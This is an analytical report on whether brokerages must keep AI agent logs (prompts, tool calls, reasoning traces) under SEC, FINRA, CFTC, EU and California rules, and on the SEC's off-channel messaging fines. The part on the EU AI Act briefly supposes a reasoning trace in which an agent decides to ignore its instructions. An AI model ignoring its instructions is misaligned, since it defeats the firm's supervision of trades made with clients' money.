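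| The client's request and the message as sent | Three years | The firm acted on one and the client received the other | Already in the top tier |
| Both orders and their confirmations | Three years | They moved the client's money | Already in the top tier |
| The representative's approval | Three years | The firm relied on it to release the trades | Already in the top tier |
| System prompt and model version | Three years after last use, with one copy per version | Every run depended on them | Already in the top tier |
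| Holdings, client profile, guidance and prices | Three years, in the version the agent read | The choice of trades rested on them | Already in the top tier |
| Reasoning trace, or the summary | Six months | It led to the trades, but no person relied on it | A complaint, an error, an alert, or reuse by staff |
| Tool calls that only looked something up | Six months | They show what the agent checked, and when | A complaint, an error or an alert |
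| Draft message | Six months if the representative changed it; otherwise dropped on sending | The sent version replaces it | A complaint about the message |
| Failed calls and duplicate copies of the context | 30 days, then dropped | They are useful mainly for finding faults | A fault that affected a client |

"Reuse by staff" applies when the representative copies the reasoning summary into the client's file to justify the sale. The firm has then relied on the summary in the ordinary sense and should keep it for as long as it keeps the trade records.

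The placement of the reasoning trace is the most open to dispute. No person relied on the trace, but the agent did, and it led to the order for 800 shares. If reliance by the agent counts, the trace belongs in the three-year tier. But the reliance test would then require keeping nearly everything in the log, because a model produces each step from all the text in front of it.

The National Archives doesn't address this, because its memo is about people using AI platforms. The memo lists five common uses: research questions, document summaries, first drafts, meeting transcripts, and document revisions. A person starts each one and can then decide what to do with the result. The agency says it may issue more guidance as new uses emerge.

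Agents are easier to deal with than people in one respect, because a firm can see whether an agent placed an order but can't see whether an employee remembered a chatbot's answer when she advised a client. Qflow suggests capturing material automatically when it enters an agency's system, instead of training thousands of staff to classify it. A brokerage could similarly set its order system to refuse any order from an agent that arrives without the log of the run.

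This works only if the harm comes from something the agent did. Suppose another agent checks every account overnight for clients who are taking too much risk. It looks at a client with 80% in stocks and decides that she needs no attention. It has sent no message and placed no order, so a rule triggered by actions would seem to allow the log to be deleted. If stocks then fell by 30%, her lawyer would want to see the log of that run.

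### When nobody knows which run mattered

A test based on use requires a person or software to judge a run while it still looks routine. People make that judgment badly, and some have an incentive to make it badly.

In early 2025, the city of Bellingham, Washington, was looking for a new supplier of utility billing software. KNKX (2026) reported that an employee asked ChatGPT for contract requirements that would "favor" one company and for one that would "exclude" another "without explicitly saying so". Reporters found the messages through a public records request. The city announced an investigation in January 2026, about a year after the contract work that NWPB (2026) describes. If the city used the resulting text in its tender, the prompts easily pass the reliance test, but the person best placed to apply that test at the time was the employee who wrote them.

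Several of the chat logs from the same reporting project end with the user asking ChatGPT how to export a chat history, according to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025). This suggests that the only copies were in staff members' ChatGPT accounts. The National Archives says that an agency hasn't necessarily "received" AI-generated material that is only stored on such a platform, so at a federal agency, ChatGPT's side of those conversations might not have counted as a record.

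Drafting prompts can also matter more than the finished text. Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) reports that the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, asked ChatGPT to reword a text so that it wouldn't sound as though the city had broken the law. The city had passed a data centre ordinance without a public hearing. An archive of final versions would contain the reworded text but not the prompt that showed what he was worried about.

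In *AI Prompts and Responses*, Diamond and Sheridan imagine a less suspicious case at a brokerage. A compliance officer uses his personal ChatGPT account to draft a supervisory procedure, the firm adopts it, and nobody keeps the prompts. The prompts' importance becomes clear only when FINRA notices that the procedure lacks key elements and asks who wrote it.

Keeping only what was relied on would also exclude discarded attempts, which a court may still require. *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking'* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026) describes a case in which one side planned to use an AI-assisted investigation as evidence. The court ordered it to hand over all the prompts and outputs, including the unsuccessful ones, so that its witnesses could be properly cross-examined.

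The same reasoning applies to an agent. Suppose the representative had run the retirement request four times, and the agent had proposed selling $40,000 of the stock fund three times and $80,000 once. If she used the $80,000 version, it would be the only one the firm relied on. A file with that run alone would make $80,000 look like the agent's usual proposal, even though the agent proposed $40,000 in the other three runs.

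### A short hold on everything

The natural reply is that the firm can postpone the judgment by saving every run in full for a fixed period, say six months, and applying the graded schedule only when that period ends. If a complaint, error or alert occurs in the meantime, the whole run becomes a full record. Ezell and colleagues similarly propose keeping complete logs for an initial period. The National Archives' investigation scenario also depends on something like this, since the security department could extract one employee's log only because the agency had been keeping everyone's.

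A default hold works well for problems that surface quickly. If the agent sells the wrong fund, the client or the firm's own checks will probably catch the error within days, while the log still exists. The hold would also preserve the three discarded runs with the $40,000 proposal. It would cover the overnight agent that did nothing, provided stocks fell soon enough.

The graded schedule does less for the retirement client, whose complaint comes after stocks have risen for a year. If she complains in month 14, the firm will have deleted the agent's reasoning but kept the guidance and the client profile in the versions the agent read. An investigator could check those documents for faults. If there were none, the investigator would know that the agent had made a poor choice, but would have no record of how it weighed the alternatives.

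The events that trigger promotion will miss some failures. If the alerts come from software that fails to recognise some unsuitable sales, the firm will delete the records of those runs and keep the ones the software caught. Anyone who later studied the archive would overestimate how well the alerts worked. Slow drift after a model update would not trigger promotion either.

Keeping a random sample would help. If the brokerage with 10,000 runs a day kept one in a hundred for three years, it would add 25,000 runs a year, or about 20 gigabytes. If one run in twenty concerns a client near retirement, the sample would include 300 of those after 60 working days, probably enough to reveal the drift. The sample would be little use to an individual client, since it would have only a 1% chance of including her run.

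Someone also has to decide what counts as a complaint or an error. The National Archives gives each agency the main responsibility for deciding which AI materials are records. A brokerage with the same freedom could classify an angry phone call as a "query" and let the hold expire. Fixed triggers, such as any written expression of dissatisfaction, any reversed trade or any request from a regulator, would leave less room for this. The hold would also have to apply to the vendor, which may have the only complete copy of the run, so the firm would need a contract obliging the vendor to stop deleting once a trigger occurs.

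The privacy of the people in the logs, legal duties to delete personal data, and the firm's exposure in lawsuits are better reasons for a short hold than the cost of storage. On the storage assumptions used earlier, six months of full logs (about 1 terabyte) would cost $1,200 a year to store, against $7,200 for three years of logs. Saving $6,000 a year is a poor reason to delete evidence about clients' money.

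The length of the hold could instead depend on how long the harm from a given kind of run usually takes to appear. Six months may be plenty for an agent that reconciles trades overnight, because the next day's accounts will expose most of its errors. For an agent that chooses investments, the hold would have to last for years, and the middle position would then require almost as much as keeping everything. Even then, a client who said she would retire in three years might discover the problem just as a three-year hold ended.

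## Whether existing record rules already cover prompts, tool calls and reasoning

The graded schedule for the retirement run was an illustration, but the brokerage also has to follow the record rules already in force. These cover much of the run, including the message to the client, the representative's approval and both orders, but probably not the agent's reasoning. A lawyer could reasonably argue either way about much of the rest, such as the system prompt and the questions that staff type into chatbots.

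Most of the dispute concerns one sentence of SEC Rule 17a-4(b)(4). It requires a broker-dealer to keep the originals of all communications it receives and copies of all those it sends, with any approvals, for at least three years if they relate to "its business as such". Internal memoranda are included. An item in an agent log therefore falls under this sentence only if it is a communication and relates to the firm's business as such. Diamond and Sheridan point out that the SEC has never clearly explained either term.

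### Whether a prompt is a communication

Diamond and Sheridan's main example is a compliance officer who has ChatGPT draft a supervisory procedure. The firm must keep the finished procedure, because another part of Rule 17a-4 requires firms to keep their compliance manuals until three years after they stop using them. It is an open question whether the firm must also keep the prompts and ChatGPT's answers.

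In ordinary usage, a communication passes from one person to another. Diamond and Sheridan compare a prompt to a research database query or a spreadsheet calculation, which firms generally do not treat as communications. This argument is strong for a simple chatbot question because, as Saurack notes, internet searches have historically not counted as records. SIFMA takes the same view, and asked for its AI exclusion only "for the avoidance of doubt".

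The rule applies to what the broker-dealer sends and receives, and doesn't mention people. If software emails a customer to warn him that his account is short of cash, the firm has to keep the email. So a communication doesn't need a human sender, but it's less clear whether it needs a human recipient.

*How and When SEC Recordkeeping Rules May Apply to AI-Generated Content* (Kumayama et al.) considers meeting summaries and similar text from Zoom and Microsoft's Copilot, and concludes that a summary is probably not a communication if it stays in the application. If somebody emails it to a colleague, the email is a communication, assuming the subject matter qualifies. The rule's words "received" and "sent" support this reading, which is easy to apply because the firm's email archive normally captures the summary when somebody emails it.

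The transmission test is harder to apply to prompts. Most prompts travel over the internet to another company's servers, so the firm has literally sent them. Diamond and Sheridan give a version of this argument for treating prompts as records. They argue that a prompt is an indirect communication with the other company's staff, who design and monitor the system and sometimes read what users type. They cite OpenAI's terms of use, which let the company use customers' content to improve its services, and a February 2026 ruling that documents a defendant had obtained from an AI system were not privileged.

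This argument is too broad, because it would also apply to Google searches and to every edit to a cloud spreadsheet, which likewise go to companies whose employees design and monitor the service. It would also make a prompt's status as a record depend on where the model runs. If a brokerage ran a model on its own machines, the same prompt would go to nobody outside the firm and would no longer be a record. The privilege ruling gives the argument little support, since a person can lose privilege by sharing material with an outsider whether or not anyone there reads it.

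Diamond and Sheridan's other textual argument against retention, which relies on the phrase "including inter-office memoranda and communications", seems weak. A memorandum can be one-sided, because its author may not expect a reply. Since the SEC listed memoranda without adding "among other things", they suggest, these may be the only one-sided communications that firms must keep. But lawyers normally read "including" as introducing examples, not a complete list. Even if the list were complete, an instruction that a representative writes to an AI agent looks a lot like an internal memorandum.

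The best argument for keeping prompts to agents is that they resemble messages between colleagues. Diamond and Sheridan observe that an exchange with a chatbot has the form of a conversation, and that the SEC has tried to make its record rules neutral between technologies. Neutrality alone doesn't settle much, because the rules still apply only if a prompt counts as a message. But suppose a representative writes to a junior colleague, "Check the Miller account and propose a sale that brings stocks down to 60%." The firm has to keep that message. If she sends the same words to one of the "digital employees" that BNY has given logins and human managers, she is delegating the same work, and the reply will affect the same client. It would be odd if the firm could delete the message because the colleague was software.

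Diamond and Sheridan also argue that keeping prompts serves the purpose of the rules, because an examiner could see from them what the compliance officer intended and how carefully he worked, and without them staff could hide shortcuts. That is a good reason to write a new rule, but a record's usefulness to an examiner doesn't determine whether the present rule covers it. Recordings of brokers' telephone calls would be just as useful, and the rule has never generally required them.

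A firm has a good case that it needn't keep an employee's idle question to a chatbot, but a much weaker one for an instruction to an agent that then does a colleague's job. Diamond and Sheridan don't expect the SEC or FINRA to give a definite answer soon, only to repeat that the rules are technology neutral. They advise firms that want to take little compliance risk to restrict business use of AI to approved tools that save prompts and outputs.

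### What counts as the firm's "business as such"

The other expression has been tested in court. The SEC sued Arete Wealth Management, a broker-dealer, along with its former general counsel and chief compliance officer, among others. Arete's representatives had sold stock in an allegedly fraudulent offering by a "sham" energy company (Perera, 2026, *Arete Wealth, GC Can't Slip SEC Claims In Offering Fraud Suit*). The only charge against Arete itself was that it had failed to keep records, including text messages.

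Arete asked the judge to dismiss the charge, arguing that the phrase "business as such" was unconstitutionally vague (Choe and Patrone, 2026, *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss*). It said that the SEC had offered "no meaningful guidance" on what the phrase covers and that no court had ever interpreted it. It also complained that the SEC had extended the rule to text messages through settlements, which bind only the parties to them, instead of through clear guidance.

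On February 26, 2026, the federal court in Chicago rejected these arguments. It also did not accept common industry practice, or some SEC commissioners' dislike of the rule, as a reason not to enforce it. "As of now," the judge wrote, "the rules say what they say." But Perera reported that the judge dismissed some claims related to off-channel communications and to settlement releases, and Choe and Patrone note that the court also dismissed parts of the fraud case.

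The ruling weakens one of Diamond and Sheridan's arguments. They suggest that drafting a compliance procedure may not be part of a broker-dealer's business as such, because that business is trading securities. But they report in a footnote that Arete argued unsuccessfully that it didn't have to keep texts about compliance matters and outside sales activities. A firm that deleted its compliance officer's prompts for this reason would be relying on a distinction that failed in Arete's case.

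The judge in *Arete*, though, was deciding only whether the case could go ahead and didn't rule on whether Arete had broken the rule. Other courts don't have to follow the decision. The messages were texts between people, so the ruling doesn't bear on whether a prompt is a communication.

It is hard to dispute that the retirement run falls under "business as such", because picking investments for a customer and placing the orders is the core work of a brokerage. The phrase matters more for agents that book meetings or draft letters to landlords. Agents like the overnight one that checks accounts for excessive risk fall in between, but a firm would probably fail to show that their work is outside the phrase, because watching over customers' holdings is part of its business.

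The nearest thing to official guidance is a sentence in a 2001 SEC release, under which the "content and audience of the message" determine whether a firm must keep it, whatever the medium. Sidley, a law firm, quotes the sentence in its guide *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* (2026) but considers it too general to be much use. The test is more helpful for agents than for text messages, because the items in an agent log have very different audiences.

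### The retirement run, item by item

The message to the client is the easy case because the brokerage sent it, a customer received it and it was about her investments. Her own sentence, "I retire in three years and want less risk," is also a communication the firm received, even though she typed it into an app and only software read it at first. FINRA publishes answers to questions about Rule 2210, its rule on communications with the public. In the December 2025 version that Diamond and Sheridan quote, FINRA holds a firm responsible for what it communicates, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. In another answer, FINRA treats what a chatbot tells investors as a communication with the public and reminds firms to keep it.

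Firms will soon produce a lot of this material. Morgan Stanley planned a summer 2026 test of digital assistants that would talk to wealth management clients at all hours, according to Reuters reporting that Saurack cites. The bank would have to keep both sides of those conversations.

Diamond and Sheridan think FINRA's answers also support keeping prompts in general. That goes further than the answers, which concern what a firm distributes or makes available to investors. A customer's prompt to the firm's chatbot is part of an exchange with an investor, but an employee's prompt to an internal tool is not.

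The representative's click on "approve" is also a record. Rule 17a-4(b)(4) covers "any approvals" of the communications a firm sends, so the brokerage must be able to show who approved the message. If the click happened on the vendor's screen, the brokerage needs a copy of that record from the vendor.

It is less clear whether the rules cover the system prompt, because it isn't a message between colleagues in any normal sense. But Rule 17a-4(b)(4) also counts sales scripts as "communications", a provision that commentators on AI seem to have overlooked. A sales script contains instructions on what to tell customers, and a firm must keep it even though customers never see it. A system prompt with instructions on how to describe bond funds to a nervous client serves the same purpose. The parts of a prompt that only restrict which tools the agent can use are less like a script. Keeping one copy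 of each version, as the graded schedule suggests, costs almost nothing and avoids a dispute over whether the rule covers the prompt.

A broker-dealer must keep a record of the two orders whether or not the tool calls that placed them count as "communications". Rule 17a-3(a)(6) requires it to make a memorandum of every order, and of any other instruction to buy or sell securities. The memorandum must show the terms of the order, the account, the times the firm received and entered the order, the price and the representative responsible for the account. If the firm used its own discretion, the memorandum must show that too. The firm must keep the memorandum for three years.

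The rule requires a record of the order, and the tool call alone wouldn't be enough. The agent's request to sell 800 shares includes the fund, whether to buy or sell, and the quantity, but not the sale price. The firm's order system adds the missing details and produces the memorandum. The firm can then argue that the original tool call is a duplicate. That argument fails if the tool call and the memorandum differ, for example because the vendor's software turned a request for 800 shares into an order for 80.

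The memorandum rule also covers unexecuted orders. Suppose the agent had first tried to sell 8,000 shares of the stock fund when the client held only 3,200. The order system would have rejected the attempt, but it would still be an order, so the firm would probably have to keep a memorandum of it for three years. The graded schedule would drop failed calls after 30 days, which is too early for this one. If the vendor's software had blocked the request before it reached the brokerage, it is unclear whether the request would count as an order.

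A firm can comply fully with this rule without recording that an agent chose the trade. The memorandum identifies the people responsible for the account and the order. In the retirement run it would name the representative, and it would still show her as responsible for the account if the agent had traded without her. European law goes further. When an EU investment firm reports a trade to its regulator, the report must identify the person or computer algorithm that made the investment decision.

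Tool calls that only looked something up are harder to fit under any rule. A request for the client's holdings is not an order, and it goes to a database, not a person. Brokerages do have to keep some of the documents that came back, on other grounds. Rule 17a-3 requires a record for each customer with details such as income, net worth and investment objectives. When the firm updates that record, it must keep the old version for six years. If the agent relied on an outdated profile, the firm should be able to find that profile long after the record of the lookup is gone. The firm's guidance on retirement portfolios probably counts as an internal memorandum if somebody circulated it to staff.

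These rules are least likely to cover the reasoning trace. Nobody sent the page or two comparing $40,000 with $80,000, and no person received it. In the SEC's terms from 2001, it had much relevant content but no audience. Under the transmission test of Kumayama and colleagues, it is text that stayed in the application that generated it.

A lawyer could still argue that the reasoning summary and encrypted signature are communications from an outside company about a customer's investments, because the model provider sent them. But the brokerage would then have to keep the signature for three years even though it can't read it, and it is hard to believe that any regulator wants that. The argument for keeping the summary would be stronger if it appeared on the representative's approval screen, because it would then explain a proposed trade to the person deciding on it, much like a note from a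 junior colleague. Firms could therefore avoid the rule by hiding the summary from staff, which gives them a reason to show their supervisors less.

Human brokers' reasons often go unrecorded too. When the SEC adopted Regulation Best Interest, its 2019 standard of conduct for brokers who advise ordinary investors, it encouraged firms to write down the basis for some recommendations but didn't require them to. Current law therefore treats an agent's reasoning much like a person's, and a duty to keep reasoning traces would require a new rule.

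The SEC came closest to an AI-specific record rule in 2023, when it proposed rules on conflicts of interest in the technology that brokers and advisers use with investors. Kumayama and colleagues list the records the proposal would have required, including how firms had tested the technology, how they had resolved conflicts, and each time someone overrode the technology. The SEC withdrew the proposal in 2025. With those records, an examiner could have learned more about how a firm managed its software, but not why the software made a given choice.

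### What FINRA has suggested

FINRA has addressed AI logs more directly than the SEC has, but its guidance doesn't create a duty to keep them. Its 2026 oversight report lists monitoring prompts and responses among the practices that firms might consider for generative AI, and adds that this "may include storing prompt and output logs". FINRA doesn't specify how long to store them, and "may include" leaves firms free to monitor in some other way. According to Saurack's summary, the report also reiterates that the ordinary rules on supervision, communications and record-keeping apply to AI as they would to any other technology.

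The 2027 report's suggestion of detailed activity logs goes further on agents, but the wording is Almazora's paraphrase, so it supports only tentative conclusions. A detailed activity log would naturally include tool calls and their results. It is unclear whether FINRA also intends the logs to include reasoning.

FINRA can't discipline a firm just for ignoring a suggestion, but it can for poor supervision, because its rules require each member to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance. If an agent sold the wrong fund for two hundred clients and the firm had no logs, the firm would have difficulty showing that anybody had supervised the agent. So the suggestions may have some practical force even though they don't create a duty to keep records. Saurack expects FINRA to issue more guidance, and eventually rules, on AI in customer communications and supervisory systems.

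### What the SEC may change

Both of the SEC's main rules on business communications are on its agenda for revision. The item for broker-dealers is titled "Rule 17a-4 'Business as Such' Clarification", according to Proskauer. For investment advisers, the SEC's staff are considering changes to address the "appropriate scope" of the rule on electronic communications, ease the burden of compliance and account for technological developments since the rule's adoption (Ropes & Gray, *SEC Announces 2026 Regulatory Agenda*, 2026).

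Sidley notes that the SEC has labelled both items "deregulatory", and takes this as a sign that the agency intends to narrow the duties. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) says the SEC might remove the phrase "business as such", as SIFMA has asked it to do.

The agenda gives October 2026 for both proposals, but neither had appeared by early December. The delay isn't very surprising, because the SEC's *Regulatory Flexibility Agenda* (2026) describes the dates as uncertain and the listed items as the chairman's priorities, which other commissioners may not share. But the SEC is working through the list. Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures* reports that the agency has published its proposal to cut executive pay disclosures, another item dated October.

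A clearer definition of "business as such" would do little to settle whether firms must keep agent logs. The phrase limits which communications a firm must keep, but it is unclear whether prompts and reasoning are communications at all. If the SEC deleted the phrase, the rule would expand to cover all communications a firm sends or receives. SIFMA would avoid this by replacing the phrase with its own narrow definition.

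Rule 17a-3 would still require the order memoranda and customer account records even if the communications rule were much narrower. The brokerage would still have to record the sale of 800 shares, but it might no longer have to keep the representative's instructions to the agent or the firm's internal guidance.

The proposals could include a definition of communications that deals with AI, since SIFMA asked for an exclusion in its letter and the adviser item mentions technology. Interim guidance would be quicker. Brian Daly, head of the SEC division responsible for investment advisers, acknowledged in February 2026 that the agency had yet to clarify which electronic communications the adviser rule covers, according to the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *IM Director Daly Delivers Remarks on AI* (2026). The Investment Adviser Association and Investment Company Institute, in their joint letter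 *Investment Adviser Recordkeeping Requirements* (2026), ask the SEC to consider guidance on new and emerging technologies while it works on the amendments.

### Advisers, futures firms, Europe and California

The adviser recordkeeping rule, Rule 204-2, may already apply to the retirement client's account alongside the broker-dealer rules, because she gave the brokerage written authority to choose her trades. In 2019 the SEC took the position that a broker with unlimited discretion over a customer's account is acting as an investment adviser, so a firm offering this service would normally register as both a broker-dealer and an adviser.

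Rule 204-2 covers written communications on four listed subjects instead of using the phrase "business as such". The subjects include the placing of orders and "any advice given or proposed to be given", so an agent's proposal can qualify even if the client never saw it. If the agent had emailed the representative to suggest selling $40,000 and she had told it to sell $80,000 instead, both messages would probably be records. The comparison inside the reasoning trace still wouldn't qualify, because nobody sent it.

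The retention period is also longer, at five years from the end of the financial year in which the firm made the last entry in the record. The client could retire after three years, discover a problem in the fourth year and still find the message and the order records on file. SIFMA wants to reduce the period to three years to match the one for broker-dealers.

Other regimes differ more in what they cover than in how long they last.

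| Rule | What it covers | Who keeps it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4(b)(4) | Communications relating to the firm's "business as such" | US broker-dealers | Three years |
| SEC Rule 17a-3(a)(6) | A memorandum of every order or instruction to trade, executed or not | US broker-dealers | Three years, under Rule 17a-4 |
| SEC Rule 204-2 | Written communications on four subjects, order memoranda and other records | Investment advisers registered with the SEC | Generally five years from the end of the financial year |
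| CFTC Rule 1.31 | Records that other futures and swaps rules require, with data on how and when electronic ones were created or changed | Futures brokers, swap dealers and others under those rules | Generally five years; for swaps, until five years after the swap ends; for recorded speech, one year |
| MiFID II, Article 16(7) | Phone calls and electronic communications about client orders and the firm's own trades | EU investment firms | Five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks |
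| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Automatic event logs from high-risk AI systems | Providers and deployers, for logs under their control | At least six months |
| California's employment regulations | Data used in, or produced by, automated decisions about applicants and staff | Employers | Four years |

Rule 1.31 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures and swaps, applies only to records that another rule already requires. For electronic records, it also covers stored data "describing how and when" the firm created or modified them. The drafters had ordinary metadata in mind, such as the time someone edited a file. But if an agent fills in an order record, its tool calls are data on how the record was created, and one could argue that the firm must keep them with it. That argument would be hard to extend to the agent's reasoning, which has more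 to do with why the record was created than how.

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms, requires firms to record phone calls as well as messages if they concern client orders, including conversations that were meant to lead to a trade but didn't. European firms operate under this rule, which undermines SIFMA's comparison of text messages with unrecorded phone calls, at least as a general principle. But the rule concerns conversations, so an agent's private working is no more clearly covered than in the United States.

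The EU AI Act is the only one of these laws that requires logs specifically from AI systems. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These are events that help identify risks or substantial changes to the system, help the provider monitor it after sale, or help the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor it in use. Article 19 requires the provider, which would be the vendor in the brokerage example, to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer.

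None of these articles mentions prompts, tool calls or reasoning. A tool call that places an order is an event under any interpretation. A firm could argue that the reasoning behind it is only commentary on the event. A regulator could reply that a trace in which the agent decides to ignore its instructions is plainly relevant to identifying a risk. Even if the regulator won, the duty would cover only logs under the firm's control. A brokerage that receives an encrypted signature has no useful control over the reasoning, and neither does its vendor.

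An agent that manages a retirement portfolio would probably fall outside these articles anyway. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing their life and health insurance, and screening them for jobs, but not choosing their investments. A bank would have to keep logs for an agent that refuses a client a $5,000 loan but not, under this Act, for one that moves $80,000 of her savings. Financial institutions that use a high-risk system must keep its logs as part of their documentation under financial services law, so they may have to keep them for much longer than six months.

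The duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. They are now due to start on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit and recruitment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

California's rule is worded more broadly. Since October 2025, the state's employment discrimination regulations have required employers to keep the data that goes into and comes out of an automated decision system. The definition covers data whether or not anyone communicated it, so the argument about senders and recipients doesn't arise. Prompts that an employer writes to rank applicants would very likely qualify, as would the rankings. A reasoning trace, if the employer has it, is also data that the system produced. A San Francisco brokerage that used one agent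 to choose among job applicants and another to choose investments for its clients would probably have to keep the first agent's readable reasoning for four years, but could usually delete the second agent's reasoning the same day.

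## What the fines for unrecorded messages achieved

Firms can ignore a retention duty for years, even one that plainly applies to them. Staff at most of the largest Wall Street firms used to discuss business by text and WhatsApp on their own phones, and their firms didn't save these messages, which regulators call off-channel communications, although the SEC's rules required it. Between December 2021 and January 2025, the SEC fined about a hundred firms over them. There has been no such campaign over AI logs, so these fines are the nearest evidence on how hard it is to enforce a duty to keep records and whether investors gain from it.

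### Eight rounds of fines

The first of these fines went to JPMorgan's broker-dealer. According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021), its employees often discussed securities business on personal devices from at least January 2018 to November 2020, and the firm saved none of those messages. JPMorgan admitted this and paid the SEC $125 million. It paid the CFTC another $75 million, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon (2021).

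Nine months later, the SEC (2022) charged sixteen firms on a single day. The firms belonged to eleven groups. Eight of these groups, including Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup, paid $125 million each. More rounds followed until January 2025. The table covers the main rounds, as listed in a review of the campaign by two compliance consultants, Beck and Dickinson. It counts affiliated firms separately.

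| Round | Firms charged | SEC penalties | Average per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 1 | $125 million | $125 million |
| September 2022 | 16 | $1.11 billion | $69 million |
| August 2023 | 11 | $289 million | $26 million |
| September 2023 | 10 | $79 million | $8 million |
| February 2024 | 16 | $81 million | $5 million |
| August 2024 | 26 | $392.75 million | $15 million |
| September 2024 | 12 | $88.2 million | $7 million |
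| January 2025 | 12 | $63.1 million | $5 million |

The SEC started with the largest broker-dealers and then widened its search, and bigger firms generally paid more, so the falling averages don't show that firms had begun to behave better. Size doesn't fully explain the fines, though. Edward Jones paid $50 million in August 2024, according to the SEC's *Twenty-Six Firms to Pay More Than $390 Million Combined* (2024). Charles Schwab, a larger firm, paid $10 million five months later, according to the SEC's *Twelve Firms to Pay More Than $63 Million Combined* (2025).

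In a 2026 statement reprinted by the CLS Blue Sky Blog, a Columbia Law School publication, the SEC counted 95 actions and $2.3 billion in fines since October 2021. Most of the money came early. *SEC Continues Focus on Off-Channel Communications*, by Stark, Druehl and DeNault, cites an SEC count of 30 actions and over $1.5 billion by August 2023, so the other 65 actions brought in less than $800 million.

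The CFTC also fined firms over unrecorded messages. On the day the SEC fined sixteen firms, the CFTC fined affiliates of the same eleven groups $710 million, according to Shearman & Sterling's *SEC And CFTC Orders Concerning Electronic Communications*. *A Long Winter's Nap?* (Briz, Magee and Kernisky, 2024) puts the penalties from the two agencies' investigations at more than $3 billion by December 2024.

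At least one CFTC commissioner objected to the agency's settlement with a subsidiary of the investment bank Piper Sandler. Pham (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Caroline D. Pham on Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Action*, wrote that the CFTC had "no evidence" of a violation of its own rules and was "double-dipping" on the SEC's case.

### How the SEC built a case

Several cases grew out of investigations into other matters. JPMorgan received subpoenas and voluntary document requests in numerous SEC investigations, and frequently didn't search its employees' phones when it responded.

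The SEC used a sample of messages that the sixteen firms collected from the personal devices of some of their staff, including senior and junior investment bankers and debt and equity traders. The sample was enough to establish that business texting was routine. The SEC concluded that the firms had failed to save most of the messages.

The sample also showed that managing directors and other senior supervisors at JPMorgan, whose job included enforcing the firm's policies, were openly discussing business on personal devices. The SEC could therefore charge the firm with failing to supervise as well as failing to keep records, and a written policy was a weak defence when those supervisors were breaking it.

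Most firms had taken some steps to address unrecorded messages. Besides the usual training and attestations, firms in the January 2025 round had searched archived messages for keywords suggesting that a conversation had moved elsewhere, according to Beck and Dickinson. Some told employees to forward unrecorded messages to their work email. The SEC found these measures insufficient.

The private equity firm KKR paid $11 million in that round, while Apollo, Carlyle and TPG each paid $8.5 million. The only difference Beck and Dickinson found in the SEC's order was how KKR treated one partner. After being caught, the partner met the compliance officer but didn't get a written reminder of the policy, and went on using unrecorded channels for substantive business.

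Another firm gave certain employees company phones with texting blocked. Those who wanted to text for work had to ask for approval, and the firm would then switch texting on and archive their messages. But the phone company mistakenly enabled texting on about 1,700 phones that the firm had not approved, and some 330,000 messages went unarchived. The firm had never tested whether its approval process worked. Many of these employees may well have assumed that anything they sent from a company phone was being saved.

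The SEC also argued, with varying confidence, that missing messages had hampered its other work. JPMorgan acknowledged that its failures had deprived investigators of evidence for long periods and "in some instances permanently". In the sixteen-firm round, the SEC wrote only that the firms had "likely deprived" it of messages.

Morgan Lewis' *The SEC's Recent Off-Channel Communications Settlements Create More Uncertainty* (2024) describes a subpoena that the SEC sent to Atom Investors, an investment adviser, in 2021 while investigating somebody else. Atom told the SEC that it had failed to keep some of the messages the subpoena covered, including messages from senior management about recommendations and trades. According to the SEC's order, this "limited the Commission staff's ability to fully investigate the unrelated matter".

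That is good evidence of an obstacle, but it doesn't show whether anyone escaped charges because of it. A regulator usually can't show much more, since it can't describe a message it has never seen.

### What moved the penalty

In 2024, Sanjay Wadhwa, then a senior SEC enforcement official, explained how his staff decided the size of a fine. They considered the firm's size, the number of people and messages involved, earlier settlements, the firm's efforts to comply, and its cooperation. According to the law firm Carlton Fields, he called self-reporting "the most significant factor in terms of moving the needle on penalties".

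The settlements support his claim. Truist, Cetera and Hilltop, which had all reported themselves, paid a combined $11.6 million in the August 2024 round, 3% of its total. In September, Atom paid nothing, and neither did the investment bank Qatalyst Partners the next day. The SEC's *Eleven Firms to Pay More Than $88 Million Combined* (2024) attributes Qatalyst's result to its self-report, cooperation and substantial efforts at compliance.

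The discount for self-reporting is hard to measure, because the firms that reported themselves were mostly smaller than those that paid $50 million. Haitong International's US broker-dealer didn't report itself but paid $400,000, less than Truist, Cetera or Hilltop, which had reported themselves.

Two fines illustrate the incentive for firms to report themselves. Santander's US broker-dealer paid $4 million in January 2025, while PJT Partners, which had reported itself, paid $600,000. Suppose PJT would otherwise have paid the same $4 million. Reporting itself was then the better choice if it thought the SEC had more than a 15% chance of catching it. If an investigation would also cost the firm $1 million in legal fees, whether or not it reported itself, the threshold rises to 32%. A firm might reasonably have put the chance of being caught above 32% while the SEC was working through the industry,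 but probably not after the SEC stopped, so the discount encourages self-reporting only while enforcement is active.

Firms' lawyers complained that the credit for self-reporting was unpredictable. Morgan Lewis points out that the Atom order doesn't explain why Atom avoided a penalty when other self-reporting firms had not. Self-reporting firms generally still had to admit liability and hire compliance consultants, according to White & Case's *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions*.

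Firms that settled early couldn't renegotiate their terms. Perella Weinberg Partners reported itself and agreed to pay $2.5 million in 2023. It later asked the SEC to change its other obligations to match those in more recent settlements. The SEC refused, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Denies Requests to Modify More Texting Settlements* (2025).

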